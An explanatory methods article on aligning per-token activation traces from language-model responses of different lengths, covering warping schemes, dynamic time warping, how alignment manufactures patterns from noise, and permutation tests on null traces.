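# Validating the Alignment of Activation Traces of Different Lengths

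## What it means to align activation traces of different lengths

A large language model writes its response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each token, every layer of the network produces a vector of numbers, called a hidden state or activation. Researchers can measure some quantity from these vectors at each token to get a time series for each response. They use these series to study when a model turns towards a refusal, where a calculation goes wrong, or whether correct and incorrect answers look different internally before the answer appears. Because responses differ in length, researchers need a rule for matching tokens in one response to tokens in another before they can average or subtract their series. This rule is called the alignment scheme, and it can create patterns that are not present in the model.

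Most of the tools for aligning activation traces come from speech engineering and neuroscience, two older fields with the same problem. Speakers say the same word at different speeds, so speech engineers in the 1970s built algorithms that stretch one recording to fit another. Neuroscientists record the same neurons over hundreds of repetitions of a task, and the animal's reaction time varies slightly between repetitions.

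### Recording a trace

An activation trace is the sequence of values that one or more features take over the tokens of one response. A feature is a single measured quantity, such as a probe score (the output of a small classifier trained to detect a concept in the hidden state), the projection of the hidden state on a chosen direction, or a latent of a sparse autoencoder (a second network that breaks hidden states into many units that are easier to interpret).

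Recording a trace usually takes two passes. In *The Geometry of Thought*, Anderson (2026) first lets the model generate T tokens in reply to a prompt of P tokens. Anderson then runs the full sequence of P + T tokens through the model again, a method usually called teacher forcing, and saves the final-layer states from this second pass. Because each position in these models draws only on earlier positions, the second pass reproduces the states of the first, apart from rounding. Anderson calls the state at the last prompt token h_0 and the state at the t-th generated token h_t, which gives a table of T + 1 rows per response. The model therefore picks token t from h_(t−1), one row before the token itself. This offset is easy to overlook, and it matters for claims that an internal change comes before a visible one.

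Some studies ignore the middle of the response. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026) also makes a teacher-forced pass over the prompt and the model's own answer, but keeps activations only at the last prompt token and the last answer token. Every response has these two positions, whatever its length, but they don't show what happens in between.

When the whole trace is kept, how noisy it is and how closely each point reflects its own token depend on how the scores are computed, before any alignment begins. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) evaluated a probe at every generated token in seven reasoning models to predict harmful responses and mathematical errors. When the score was computed from one token at a time, it changed by 0.26 on average between consecutive tokens, on a scale from 0 to 1. They got a much steadier,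 usable curve by giving the probe the largest value so far in each dimension of its input. But each point on that curve depends on all the tokens before it, so an event at token 50 can still hold the score up at token 150.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) points out that a model takes its own earlier tokens as input, so the hidden state at a generated token reflects both the model's knowledge and the text it has already generated. No alignment separates the two, so two traces can have the same shape simply because their texts do.

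### Rules that need no fitting

Suppose a probe scores each token of two responses, one 200 tokens long and the other 500. Both contain a refusal, which starts at token 40 in the short response and at token 300 in the long one. The table shows which token of the long response each scheme matches to token 100 of the short one, with the schemes ordered from least to most flexible. T is the length of the response and a is the position of the event, here the start of the refusal.

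| Scheme | Place of token t on the shared axis | Numbers fitted per trace | Token 100 of the short response meets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count from the start | t | none | token 100 |
| Count from the end | t − T | none | token 400 |
| Relative position | t / T | none | token 250 |
| Anchor event | t − a | none, but someone must locate a | token 360 |
| Shift | t − s | one | depends on the fit |
| Linear warp | αt + β, with α > 0 | two | depends on the fit |
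| Piecewise linear warp | a rising line with bends | two, plus two per bend | depends on the fit |
| Dynamic time warping | no formula; the cheapest matching that keeps the order | a path of 500 to 699 pairs | one or more tokens, depending on the fit |

Counting tokens from the start is right for a process that begins with the response and moves at the same rate per token regardless of the response's length. That is plausible for opening phrases and less so later on. *LARFT* (2026), a study of how models follow instructions about length, found that the hidden state at the first generated token already correlates with the final length, mainly from around layer 10 upwards. In that setting at least, the states of short and long responses already differ at token 1. Counting from the start also creates a sampling problem, because past token 200 the average contains only the longer responses.

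Counting from the end suits processes tied to the finish, such as stating a final answer, but only if the response actually finished. Anderson stops generation at 512 tokens, and the last token of a response that reaches such a cap is only the point where it was cut off. Whether the start or the end works better has to be tested. In *Time-warping analysis for biological signals*, Krotov, Sharif Razavian and colleagues (2025) recorded the hand speed of people trying to hit a target with a bullwhip. Aligning the throws at the start of the movement flattened the main peak in the average. Aligning them at the moment the whip came closest to the target gave an average that looked more like the individual throws.

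Aligning by relative position assumes that the long response goes through the same stages as the short one, at a constant two fifths of the speed. *Answer Probing-Guided Search for Diverse Solution Exploration of LLMs* (2026) uses this method. It cuts each response at 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of its length and averages the representations of these prefixes within each category of solution. This assumption fails when part of a response has a fixed length. An opening sentence of 20 tokens fills 10% of the short response but 4% of the long one, so the text after it is misaligned. Relative position also requires the final length, which is unknown until the response ends, so a monitor that runs during generation cannot use it.

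Chrabąszcz and colleagues plot their averages on a variant of this scale, with the prompt from 0 to 100% and the reasoning from 100 to 200%. The boundary at 100% is an anchor event, a moment set to the same time in every trace. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) relies on an anchor more directly, examining 146 episodes in which models corrected themselves after changes to their activations pushed them off topic. Certain sparse-autoencoder latents fired at 4.4 times their baseline level during the off-topic stretch and at 2.1 times after the correction point. Anchoring is appropriate when the timing of a process depends on the event, but it becomes less reliable further from the event, because two responses may be at different stages 200 tokens later. Researchers also have to find the event, by searching for a phrase or using a classifier, and any error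 in locating it shifts the whole trace.

A response can contain more than one event to align to, and the choice of event affects which patterns are visible. Williams, Poole and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Precise Temporal Patterns in Large-Scale Neural Recordings*, describe rats that had to press a lever twice. The interval between presses ranged from 521 to 976 milliseconds in the middle 90% of trials. One neuron fires after the first press and another after the second. Aligning trials to either press sharpens the activity of the neuron that fires after it and blurs the activity of the other.

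### Fitted warps

The remaining schemes estimate the timing from the activations themselves. In the framework of Williams and colleagues, a template holds the typical value of each feature at each point of shared time, and every trial has a warp, an increasing function ω_k(t) that says which point of the template the trial has reached at time t. With X for the data, X̃ for the template, K trials, N features and T time points, the fit minimizes

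(1/NTK) Σ (X̃[ω_k(t), n] − X[k, t, n])²

over the template and all the warps together. The algorithm alternates. It holds the template fixed and finds the best warp for each trial, then holds the warps fixed and recomputes the template, and it repeats this until the error stops falling. Each trial gets a single warp that all its features share. This is a substantive assumption, that one clock drives everything in the recording, and it is also what makes it possible to test a warp on a feature that played no part in fitting it.

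The trials in these experiments all have the same number of time points, but language-model responses differ in length, so the formula does not fit them as it stands. Anyone applying it to responses has to decide how to handle the part of the template that extends past the end of a short response, and how to weight the errors. A plain sum over tokens gives the 500-token response two and a half times the influence of the 200-token one.

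Using a shift assumes that every response follows the same course at the same speed after an unknown delay. A linear warp lets the speed differ between responses but not within one. Piecewise linear warps let the speed change at a few points, called knots, for example when one response spends longer on a calculation and then concludes at the normal pace. Williams and colleagues compare a shift with a linear warp on neural activity from a monkey reaching for a target after a variable wait. The shift aligned the activity around the start of the movement but misaligned the earlier activity evoked by the target's appearance. The linear warp, which has one more parameter per trial, aligned both.

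These families contain the fixed rules. Counting from the start, counting from the end and anchoring to an event are shifts with s chosen by hand, and relative position is a linear warp with α = 1/T and β = 0. A fitted warp with no penalty on its size always matches the data at least as well as the fixed rule it contains, so a closer match is not evidence in its favor. Fitting does sometimes reveal patterns that the fixed rules hide. In the lever-pressing rats, a fitted shift revealed oscillations of 6 to 7 cycles per second that did not appear under alignment to the first press, to the second, or to both at once.

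### Dynamic time warping

Dynamic time warping (DTW) does away with straight lines and, in its basic form, with the template too. It takes two traces, x of length N and y of length M, and a cost c(i,j) for pairing token i of x with token j of y. The squared difference of two probe scores will do, or the distance between two vectors if the traces have several features. Let D(i,j) be the lowest total cost of matching the first i tokens of x with the first j tokens of y. Then

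D(i,j) = c(i,j) + min( D(i−1,j), D(i,j−1), D(i−1,j−1) )

The three terms correspond to reaching the pair (i,j) by a step along x alone, along y alone, or along both. The calculation starts from D(1,1) = c(1,1). The other cells in the first row and first column have only one predecessor each, so their values are running sums. For the example traces, the grid has 200 × 500 = 100,000 cells. The last cell holds the total cost, and tracing the choices back from it recovers the matching.

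Sakoe and Chiba (1978), in *Dynamic Programming Algorithm Optimization for Spoken Word Recognition*, set out the conditions the path must meet. It starts by pairing the first tokens of the two traces and ends by pairing the last. It never goes backwards in either trace and advances by at most one token at a time, so every token has a partner. Within these limits, one token can pair with a hundred. Giorgino (2009), in *Computing and Visualizing Dynamic Time Warping Alignments in R*, notes that DTW has no separate penalty for such repetition, unlike some other algorithms for matching sequences. For example, the traces (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1, 0) have a DTW cost of zero. DTW is appropriate when two responses pass through the same stages in the same order, from first to last, and differ only in how long each stage lasts. Giorgino also describes an open-ended version, which matches one trace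 to the best-fitting opening part of the other and can be used when a token cap cuts off a response.

Sakoe and Chiba also limited the warping, because too much flexibility made different words hard to tell apart. One limit is a band, |i − j| ≤ r, which keeps the path near the diagonal. It works for traces of similar length, but if the lengths differ by more than r, the final pair lies outside the band and no path exists, as Giorgino points out. The example traces would need r of at least 300, and a band that wide lets the first token of the short response pair with any of the first 301 tokens of the long one. A slanted band around the line from the first pair to the last solves this. Sakoe and Chiba's other limit restricts the path's slope by requiring some diagonal steps after each run of steps along one trace. In their tests on spoken Japanese digits, one version of their algorithm made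 the fewest errors with a setting that allows a stretch of at most two to one, which would leave a 200-token and a 500-token response with no valid alignment.

Another option is to resample both traces to the same length and then apply a narrow band, which matches moments by relative position while allowing small local shifts. Ratanamahatana and Keogh, in *Everything you know about Dynamic Time Warping is Wrong*, compared resampling with keeping the original lengths on four datasets and found no statistically significant difference in classification accuracy. Across seven datasets, the best band was between 1% and 10% of the length. However, they measured whether the nearest neighbour of a series belongs to the same class, and a matching can lead to accurate classification even when it pairs the wrong moments.

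The total cost D(N,M) grows with the number of pairs, so it must be normalized before it can be compared across responses of different lengths. Ratanamahatana and Keogh list dividing by the length of the path, the shorter series or the longer series as options. None of these is quite neutral for the recurrence above, because a diagonal step adds one cost where two separate steps would add two, so the minimum favours diagonals. Giorgino classes this recurrence as lacking a proper per-step cost. Sakoe and Chiba's symmetric form counts the cost of a diagonal step twice. The weights on every path then add up to N + M (700 in the example), so dividing the total cost by N + M gives a true average.

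Researchers already apply DTW to language-model output. *DRIFTLENS* (2026) labels the steps in a model's written reasoning and uses a normalized DTW score to measure how much stored information about the user changes their sequence. How DTW handles length can greatly affect the results of such work. *MOSS-ChatV* (2025) trained a model to reason about video, using a reward based on the distance between its reasoning and an annotated chain of steps. Plain DTW inflated the distance between sequences of unequal length, and the model learned to cut its reasoning drastically short. *MOSS-ChatV* then switched to a version of DTW that matches only part of a sequence.

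### Three claims an alignment may have to support

A researcher may use aligned traces to claim that the traces share a time course, that their timing really varies, or that two groups of responses differ once aligned. These claims are separate because responses can share a time course with identical timing, and so need no warping, and two groups can differ on average even if neither has a typical time course.

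Traces share a time course if the same pattern recurs in most responses after differences in timing are removed. This is hard to establish because a flexible warp also lines up peaks in noise.

The claim about timing is that a response whose warp runs late really did reach that stage late. Krotov and colleagues measure variability in timing as the spread of the warps, separately from variability in amplitude. But warps fitted to noise also have a spread, so the spread means little on its own. Differences in amplitude can also be mistaken for differences in timing. Williams and Linderman (2021), in *Statistical Neuroscience in the Single Trial Limit*, distinguish trials that run through the same activity at a different speed from trials that run through it at a different strength, and with a single noisy feature the two can be hard to tell apart. Evidence from outside the fit helps check the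 timing. In the monkey data, the fitted shifts closely tracked the start of the hand movement (R² = 0.9), although the fit was made without data on the movement. In a language-model response, the marker that introduces the final answer could provide the same kind of check, provided the fit did not use it.

Studies often aim to compare groups of traces. Chrabąszcz and colleagues report that the average scores of correct and incorrect answers start to diverge where the prompt ends and the reasoning begins. That boundary is at the same place on their axis for every trace, so the finding depends less on the stretching than a claim about the middle of the reasoning would. An alignment can shrink or exaggerate a difference between groups. If two groups differ only in how long a stage lasts, DTW removes the difference, as it does for (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1, 0). If the groups differ in trace length,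 the scheme treats them differently from the outset. Length may well be informative in itself. *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026), for example, includes the number of generated tokens among its baseline predictors.

A claim that traces share a time course should first be tested against null traces, which lack the structure in question but keep other properties of the data. The whole alignment has to be rerun on each null dataset, and the real traces should agree better than the null ones do. Fitting the warp on one feature and testing it on another also helps check the timing, because a warp that follows noise in one probe should not align a second probe with independent noise. Cross-validation shows whether the data justify a linear warp over a shift, or any warp over none. Running the procedure on traces whose true alignment is known shows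 whether it can recover timing differences of the size it reports. A claimed difference between groups has to be tested under other alignment schemes, since a gap that appears only when traces are aligned by relative position may come from the lengths of the responses.

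## How alignment produces patterns from noise

A fitted alignment places each trace where it best matches a reference, such as a template, another trace or an event. If the traces are pure noise, their placement depends on that noise, so averaging no longer cancels the noise out. The resulting pattern recurs in new data and gets smoother as researchers add traces, just as a real pattern would.

### Matching noise to a template

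The best-known example comes from cryo-electron microscopy, a method for imaging frozen molecules. Biologists limit the electron dose to avoid damaging the molecules, so each image is mostly noise. To recover a molecule's shape, they often align many images to a reference picture and average them. In the experiment called "Einstein from noise", the images contain only noise and the reference is a portrait of Einstein, yet the portrait appears in the average. This effect was central to a dispute that began in 2013, when critics questioned whether the images behind a published HIV structure contained any molecules.

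Balanov, Huleihel and Bendory (2026), in *Einstein from Noise*, worked out what such an average converges to. They use one-dimensional signals, so the setup carries over easily to activation traces. Take K noise traces y_1, …, y_K of d points each, and a template x. For each trace, find the shift s_k that gives the largest overlap with the template, Σ_t y_k(t + s)·x(t). Points that run off one end re-enter at the other. Then average the shifted traces:

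A(t) = (1/K) Σ_k y_k(t + s_k)

The effect is easiest to see when the template is a single spike. Suppose each trace has 100 points of independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the template is 1 at token 50 and 0 elsewhere. The overlap is then the value that the shift moves to token 50, so the best shift moves the trace's largest value there. The largest of 100 values is about 2.5 on average. The average of the aligned traces therefore has a peak of about 2.5 at token 50 and is about −0.025 everywhere else. Without alignment, it would be near zero throughout. With 200 traces, the standard error of the peak is about 0.03. Adding more traces reduces this error but leaves the peak at about 2.5.

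Other templates have the same effect, because the largest of several quantities with mean zero has a positive mean. Let a and b be the overlaps at two different shifts. Since max(a, b) = (a + b)/2 + |a − b|/2, and a and b both have mean zero, the expected maximum is half the expected absolute difference between them. Allowing more shifts never lowers this expected maximum. Balanov and colleagues use this bound to prove that the average correlates positively with the template for a very wide class of zero-mean noise, including noise that is not Gaussian and noise whose neighbouring points are correlated. Language-model responses don't wrap around when shifted, but the argument still works for them if tokens missing after a shift count as zero.

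A stronger result holds for white Gaussian noise, meaning independent values with equal variance. Any template is a sum of waves of different frequencies, each with a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (where its peaks fall). If every non-zero frequency is present in the template, the phases of the average converge to those of the template as K grows, and the mean squared error of each phase shrinks in proportion to 1/K. The magnitudes converge to positive values that need not be proportional to the template's. The average therefore has its peaks and edges roughly where the template has them, but their relative heights can differ. When the traces also become very long, the magnitudes become proportional to the template's, provided that no single frequency dominates the template and that it barely resembles shifted copies of itself. The average is then a copy of the template multiplied by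 σ√(2 log d), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise.

Probe scores at neighbouring tokens are usually correlated, so white noise is a poor model of them. In simulations where the correlation between two points of noise depended only on the distance between them, the phase error in short signals stopped shrinking as K grew. In signals of 1,024 points, it again fell as 1/K.

In a probe score, the false pattern would look like whatever the researcher expected to find. Suppose someone believes that a deception probe spikes just before a false statement, draws a template with a spike, and aligns 200 responses to it. The average will show a sharp spike on a flat baseline, with narrow error bars. Aligning null traces to the same template would expose the problem, because they would show the spike too. Splitting the responses into halves would not expose it, because both halves are aligned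 to the same template and produce the same spike.

Discarding the traces that fit a template badly adds a second bias to the one from aligning them to it. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2021) found in *Quantification of Model Bias Underlying the Phenomenon of "Einstein from Noise"* that averaging only the noise images that correlate best with a reference is enough to bring out the reference. Balanov, Zabatani and Bendory (2025) describe the same problem in *Structure from Noise*, for software that searches microscope images for patches resembling a template.

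Yin and Ling (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of the Structure from Noise Phenomenon in Generalized Procrustes Problems*, analyse alignment by rotation instead of shifting, which is relevant to anyone who rotates one set of hidden-state vectors onto another. For pure Gaussian noise, the expected average after alignment is the template, stretched or shrunk along its principal directions. More observations make this false structure more stable but do not remove it. In the main case they treat, a real signal of strength η changes the expected average only by an amount of order η², so a weak signal hardly affects it.

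### Re-estimating the template

The alternating algorithm of Williams and colleagues estimates its template from the data, which might seem to avoid the problem. It does not. Suppose we fit noise traces with a template c·x, where x has unit length and c sets its size. If μ is the average best overlap between a trace and x, the expected squared error per trace is

E|y|² − 2cμ + c²

The error is smallest at c = μ, where it is μ² lower than the error of a flat template. For the spike, μ is 2.5, so the error falls from 100 to about 93.7. A flat template is the correct answer for pure noise, but some template with a bump always fits better. More flexible warps make this problem worse, which is one reason to cross-validate them.

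Balanov, Huleihel and Bendory (2025), in *Expectation-Maximization for Low-SNR Multi-Reference Alignment*, studied how a template changes over many rounds of re-estimation by expectation-maximization. This algorithm averages over all possible shifts of a trace, giving more weight to the more probable ones. In their theory, with unlimited pure noise, the phases of the starting template never change, while the magnitudes slowly shrink towards zero. A wave that starts with a small magnitude m, in units of the noise's standard deviation, keeps about 1/√(1 + 2rm²) of that magnitude after r rounds. For m = 0.1, that is 45% after 200 rounds.

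With a finite number of traces, the phases drift away from the starting template, and the squared error grows at most in proportion to r²/K. The template can therefore stop resembling the starting one after a few dozen rounds if the dataset is small. This doesn't show that the final template is a real pattern, since it may have drifted towards chance features of the sample.

The theory does not cover algorithms that give each trace its single best warp, such as the one by Williams and colleagues, but Balanov and colleagues simulated a version that gives each image its single best shift. They hid a picture of Newton in 20,000 noisy images and started from a portrait of Einstein. When the noise was strong enough, the result after 200 rounds still resembled Einstein. With less noise, it switched abruptly to Newton.

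At intermediate noise levels, expectation-maximization could also fit the data better while its estimate got worse. In one run, the estimate approached Newton for about 50 rounds and then deteriorated. The log-likelihood, which measures how well the model fits the data, rose sharply just as the deterioration began.

Repeatedly fitting probe scores to a template can sharpen a chance bump. If the starting template is a single response whose score happens to jump around token 120, the final average may also show a clean jump there, even though the other responses share no pattern with it.

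### Minimizing over matchings

Dynamic time warping can produce false agreement between two traces even without a template. Take x = (0, 1, 0, 0) and y = (0, 0, 1, 0). Compared point by point, they differ by 1 at the second and third tokens, so the total squared difference is 2. Their correlation is −1/3. The table gives the cumulative distances D(i,j).

| | y₁ = 0 | y₂ = 0 | y₃ = 1 | y₄ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
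| x₁ = 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ = 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| x₃ = 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| x₄ = 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The last cell is 0, so the traces match perfectly. The path pairs x₁ with both y₁ and y₂, then the peak x₂ with the peak y₃, and then both x₃ and x₄ with y₄. Every pair has equal values, and the correlation across the pairs is 1.

DTW gives a distance of 0 between any two traces that are flat at the same baseline except for one peak of the same height, as long as neither peak is on the first or last token. Each trace then has at least one baseline token on each side of its peak, so DTW can pair the baseline tokens before the peaks with each other, then the two peaks, then the remaining baseline tokens, and the values in every pair are equal. For responses of 200 and 500 tokens, the peaks can be in 198 × 498 = 98,604 combinations of positions, and the DTW distance is 0 in all of them,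 including when the peak is at token 2 of the first response and token 499 of the second.

The peaks have to be interior because DTW always pairs the first tokens of the two traces with each other, and likewise the last tokens. Moving the peak of x to the first token gives (1, 0, 0, 0), whose DTW distance from y is 2, no lower than the point-by-point distance.

More generally, the distance is zero exactly when two traces go through the same values in the same order, counting consecutive repeats as one. A perfect match therefore rules out a second burst in one trace that the other lacks, but it does not show whether the bursts happened at similar times.

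Real traces are noisy and seldom match perfectly, but the minimization still lowers the distance between them. Two traces of ten tokens have 1,462,563 possible matchings, and DTW selects the one with the smallest distance. The point-by-point matching is one of them, so for traces of equal length the DTW distance cannot exceed the point-by-point distance.

Alignment is especially likely to produce false patterns from probe scores. Many probes output a number between 0 and 1 and stay near one end most of the time, so any two bursts have nearly the same height. Rescaling every trace to run from 0 to 1 also makes burst heights similar. Suppose each response contains one brief burst at a random token. The ordinary average is a low, broad hump, while the average after DTW is a tall, narrow peak that looks like a stage every response passes through. The fitted paths also give a delay for each response,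 which a researcher might interpret as a difference in processing speed. If the bursts are accidental, the delays only measure how far apart they happened to occur.

### Choosing the anchor from the signal

An anchor event can cause the same problem if its position depends on the signal that researchers later average. For example, they might set time zero at the first token where a refusal score passes 0.8 and then examine the average score before that point.

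A random walk that starts at 0 and moves up or down by 1 with equal probability at each step has an average position of 0 at every step, taken over many walks. If the walks are instead aligned to the moment each first reaches 10, every walk was at 9 one step earlier and at 8 two steps earlier, because it had not yet touched 10. Three steps earlier, it was at 7 in three quarters of cases and at 9 in the rest, for an average of 7.5. Four steps earlier, the average was 7. The aligned average therefore rises towards the threshold, even though the walks were generated with no upward trend. The spread between walks also vanishes just before the crossing, which makes the rise look very consistent.

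The shape of the average depends on how the signal fluctuates. A random walk stays at the threshold on average after reaching it. A score that tends to return to its baseline falls back, so the average has a peak. If the values at successive tokens are independent, the average has an isolated spike with no rise before it, but smoothing the values creates a rise. For example, if a score averages the latest 20 tokens of white noise and is high at one token, half of its window was the same ten tokens earlier, so its expected value was already half as far above the mean. The average therefore rises in a straight line over 20 tokens. Researchers have good reason to smooth single-token probe scores because they fluctuate so much, but any rise about as long as the smoothing window may be an artifact of the smoothing.

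Neuroscientists have argued about this effect in the readiness potential, a slow build-up of voltage at the scalp that starts a second or more before people make a spontaneous movement. Researchers discovered it in 1965 by averaging recordings aligned to the movement, and took it as a sign of planning and preparation. In Benjamin Libet's later experiments, the build-up began at least 300 milliseconds before the time when people reported feeling an urge to move. Many concluded that the brain starts voluntary movements before the person is aware of deciding.

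Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, proposed another explanation. In their model, activity receives a weak constant push, leaks away in proportion to its level and fluctuates at random. A movement follows when the activity crosses a threshold. Because the push leaves the activity just below the threshold, the fluctuations largely determine when the crossing happens. Averages aligned to movement show a gradual rise because they include only stretches that ended in a crossing, which Schurger and colleagues call a "backward selection bias". They chose the model's three parameters to fit how long people waited before moving, then used the same values to predict the shape of the readiness potential. The prediction closely matched the voltage recorded from 3 to 0.15 seconds before movement (r² = 0.96).

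Schurger and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they aligned trials to an event that did not depend on the signal. While people waited to move spontaneously, a click at an unpredictable time told them to move at once. If activity constantly drifts up and down, people should respond fastest when the click comes while activity is near the threshold. In the half second before the click, the voltage was more negative on trials with fast responses than on those with slow ones. Fast and slow responses were spread over the trial in the same way, so a general build-up of readiness does not explain the difference. The result shows that fluctuations without a planned movement can look like the start of a readiness potential, but the researchers noted that it doesn't prove the readiness potential consists of such fluctuations.

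Later work kept both possibilities open. Schurger (2018), in *Specific Relationship between the Shape of the Readiness Potential*, replaced the model's white noise with noise correlated over time, which is closer to what brain recordings show. Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues (2018), in *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action*, compared people who chose when to skip a trial with people who skipped on instruction. The variability of the voltage across trials fell before self-initiated skips, which suggests a consistent preparatory process. A fall in variability is weak evidence without the comparison to instructed skips, because aligning trials to a threshold crossing also makes them converge, as it does for the random walk. *Probing for intentions* (2025) still describes the process behind the readiness potential as contested.

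Researchers who study language models often use an anchor from the text, such as the first word of a refusal. This anchor is not fully independent of the probe score, because the model picks each token from the hidden state that the probe reads. If random fluctuations in that state help to trigger a refusal, the average score will rise before refusals even when the model does no preparation. The rise would form a smooth ramp that ends at the anchor, and it could easily be mistaken for an early decision to refuse.

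One check is to count how often a similar rise occurs without a refusal after it. Schurger and colleagues note that devices that try to detect an intention to move from brain signals raise false alarms, because fluctuations often approach the threshold without crossing it. A counterpart to the click in their experiment would be to interrupt responses at random tokens and see whether the score at that moment predicts what the model does next. Another check is to count how many responses contribute at each distance from the anchor, since early refusals have few tokens before them.

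### Steps and ramps

Alignment can also change the apparent shape of a real event. Suppose a probe score jumps from 0.1 to 0.9 in every response, at a token equally likely to be anywhere from 50 to 150. If the traces are aligned at their first token, the average climbs in a straight line over those 100 tokens. At token 100 it is about 0.5, a value that no single response has. In general, the average of such jumps follows the cumulative distribution of their positions, so it reflects when the jumps happen and not how fast each one is.

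This possibility led to a long dispute over neurons in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), a monkey brain area involved in choosing where to look. While a monkey judges which way a cloud of dots is moving, the firing rate of these neurons, averaged across trials, ramps up or down. Neuroscientists commonly interpreted this ramp as the gradual accumulation of evidence. In *Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps during decision-making*, Latimer, Yates and colleagues (2015) asked whether the firing rate might instead step suddenly on each trial, at a time that varies between trials. They fitted a ramping model and a stepping model to 40 neurons that ramped on average. When they aligned the trials to the step times inferred by the stepping model, the average firing rates showed steps instead of ramps.

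A procedure that searches each trial for its best step will find one even in a noisy ramp. Latimer and colleagues acknowledged that those aligned plots do not rule out ramping, and based their case on a formal comparison of the models. The stepping model did better for 31 of the 40 neurons by a criterion that penalizes extra parameters. The evidence was strong for stepping in 25 neurons and for ramping in 6. Both models reproduced the average firing rate fairly well, with R² of 0.94 for stepping and 0.78 for ramping. They differed more on the variance across trials, with R² of 0.40 for stepping and −0.49 for ramping, which is worse than predicting a constant. The inferred steps also predicted the monkey's choice better than spike counts did, even though the model was fitted without the choices.

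Shadlen, Kiani and colleagues (2016) objected in a *Comment* on the study that this conclusion depended on unsupported assumptions about when the monkeys were accumulating evidence. They also argued that stepping explains existing data less well than accumulation does. Latimer, Yates and colleagues replied in their *Response to Comment* that the criticism addressed extrapolations they had not made, and they defended the model comparison. Another challenge was that the ramping model had an upper limit on the firing rate but no lower one. Pillow, a co-author of the original study, co-wrote a separate response to that challenge.

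The original models did not settle whether LIP neurons step or ramp. *Discrete Stepping and Nonlinear Ramping Dynamics Underlie Spiking Responses of LIP Neurons* (Zoltowski et al., 2019) gave both models a more realistic description of spiking and still found that stepping described more neurons better. After extending the ramping model further, the researchers concluded that both steps and nonlinear ramps underlie the responses. Results were similarly ambiguous in *Slowly evolving dopaminergic activity modulates the moment-to-moment probability of reward-related self-timed movements*, where about half of single trials fitted a ramp best and half a step. The researchers there favoured ramps because of other evidence.

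Part of the difficulty was that early studies recorded few neurons at a time, so averaging over trials was the main way to reduce noise. *Large-scale high-density brain-wide neural recording in nonhuman primates* (2025) explains that LIP neurons that respond to the same location are scattered, which makes it hard to record many of them together. With newer probes, *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions* (2023) recorded 54 to 203 LIP neurons per session, along with neurons in the superior colliculus, which receives signals from LIP. Average activity in the two areas was similar during the decision, but single trials revealed different dynamics.

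Alignment can just as easily produce the reverse error, a false step, in a probe score. Suppose a score follows a random walk whose token-to-token changes have a standard deviation of 0.02. Aligning 100-token stretches to their largest single increase produces an average that jumps by about 0.05 at time zero and drifts slowly downward on either side. Aligning the same walk to its first crossing of a threshold produces a ramp instead. Researchers who work with language models have an advantage here because they can record every unit in every response and look at individual traces before averaging. If the individual traces are too noisy to show whether they step or ramp, researchers cannot determine this from the shape of an aligned average.

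## Running the same alignment on null traces

Running an alignment on null traces shows how good a result the procedure gives when there is nothing to find. Researchers choose a statistic, a single number that measures the effect they claim. This might be the average correlation between each aligned trace and the mean of the others for a shared time course, or the drop in error when each response gets its own warp for variable timing. They then build many null datasets, repeat the whole alignment on each and compute the same statistic. If null datasets often do as well as the real one, the result is no evidence for the claim. Researchers should choose the statistic before they see any results, because someone who tries ten has a good chance of finding one that favours the real data by luck.

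### Refitting on every null dataset

Fitting the warps once, to the real data, and reusing them on the null traces saves time but makes the test far too easy to pass. In the earlier example, the average of 200 noise traces aligned to a spike at token 50 peaks at about 2.5. When new shifts are fitted to 200 new noise traces, their average also peaks at about 2.5, give or take 0.03, so the original peak looks unremarkable.

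Reusing the old shifts on the null traces moves an arbitrary value from each trace to token 50. The null average there is then about 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√200, or 0.07. The original peak is 35 standard deviations higher, so no null dataset will come close. The test will return its smallest possible p-value, falsely indicating a pattern in pure noise.

Refitting has to include every choice that depended on the data. If researchers dropped the traces that fitted worst, or tried three kinds of warp and kept the best, they have to do the same with each null dataset. If they estimated the template from the real traces, they also have to re-estimate it from each null dataset, but they can keep a template they fixed in advance.

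Refitting the alignment on null traces usually takes a manageable amount of computing time. Williams and colleagues typically fit their simpler warps to data with 1,000 neurons, 100 time points and 1,000 trials in a minute or less on a laptop. At that speed, 999 refits take less than 17 hours, and they can run in parallel.

### Computing the p-value

If b of the B null datasets do at least as well as the real one, the p-value is

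p = (1 + b) / (1 + B)

For example, if 12 of 999 null datasets do at least as well as the real one, p = 13/1,000 = 0.013. The 1 added to both the numerator and the denominator counts the real dataset. If the null hypothesis is true, the real dataset is one more draw among 1,000 and is equally likely to have any rank, so it ranks 13th or better with probability 13/1,000. Some software reports b/B instead, which can give a p-value of 0 after only three null datasets, where the formula above gives 1/4.

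With B null datasets, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(1 + B), so reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 null datasets and reaching 0.001 takes at least 999. The estimated p-value also varies from run to run. At p = 0.013 with 999 null datasets, its standard error is about 0.004, so a result close to the chosen threshold needs more null datasets.

Ties count towards b. In the earlier example of two traces with a single peak each, moving the peaks to random interior tokens gives a DTW distance of 0 in every null run, so b = B and p = 1. Counting only the null runs with a smaller distance than the real data would give the smallest possible p-value.

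Agreement can be weak even when the p-value is small. With thousands of responses, an average correlation of 0.42 may be reliably higher than a null value of 0.40, even though the alignment procedure produces nearly all of that correlation from noise. Researchers should therefore report the typical null correlation next to the real one.

### What each null keeps and destroys

A p-value only applies to the particular null that produced it. The table lists the main options.

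| Null traces | What they keep | What they destroy | Claim they test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens shuffled within each trace | The values and the length | All order, including smoothness | The order of the values matters |
| Blocks of tokens rearranged | Order within each block | The order of longer stages | Traces pass through the same stages in the same order |
| Tokens shuffled within blocks | The broad course of each trace | Order within each block | The agreement depends on fine detail |
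| Whole traces given new partners | Every trace, intact | The link between partners | Partners resemble each other more than other pairs do |
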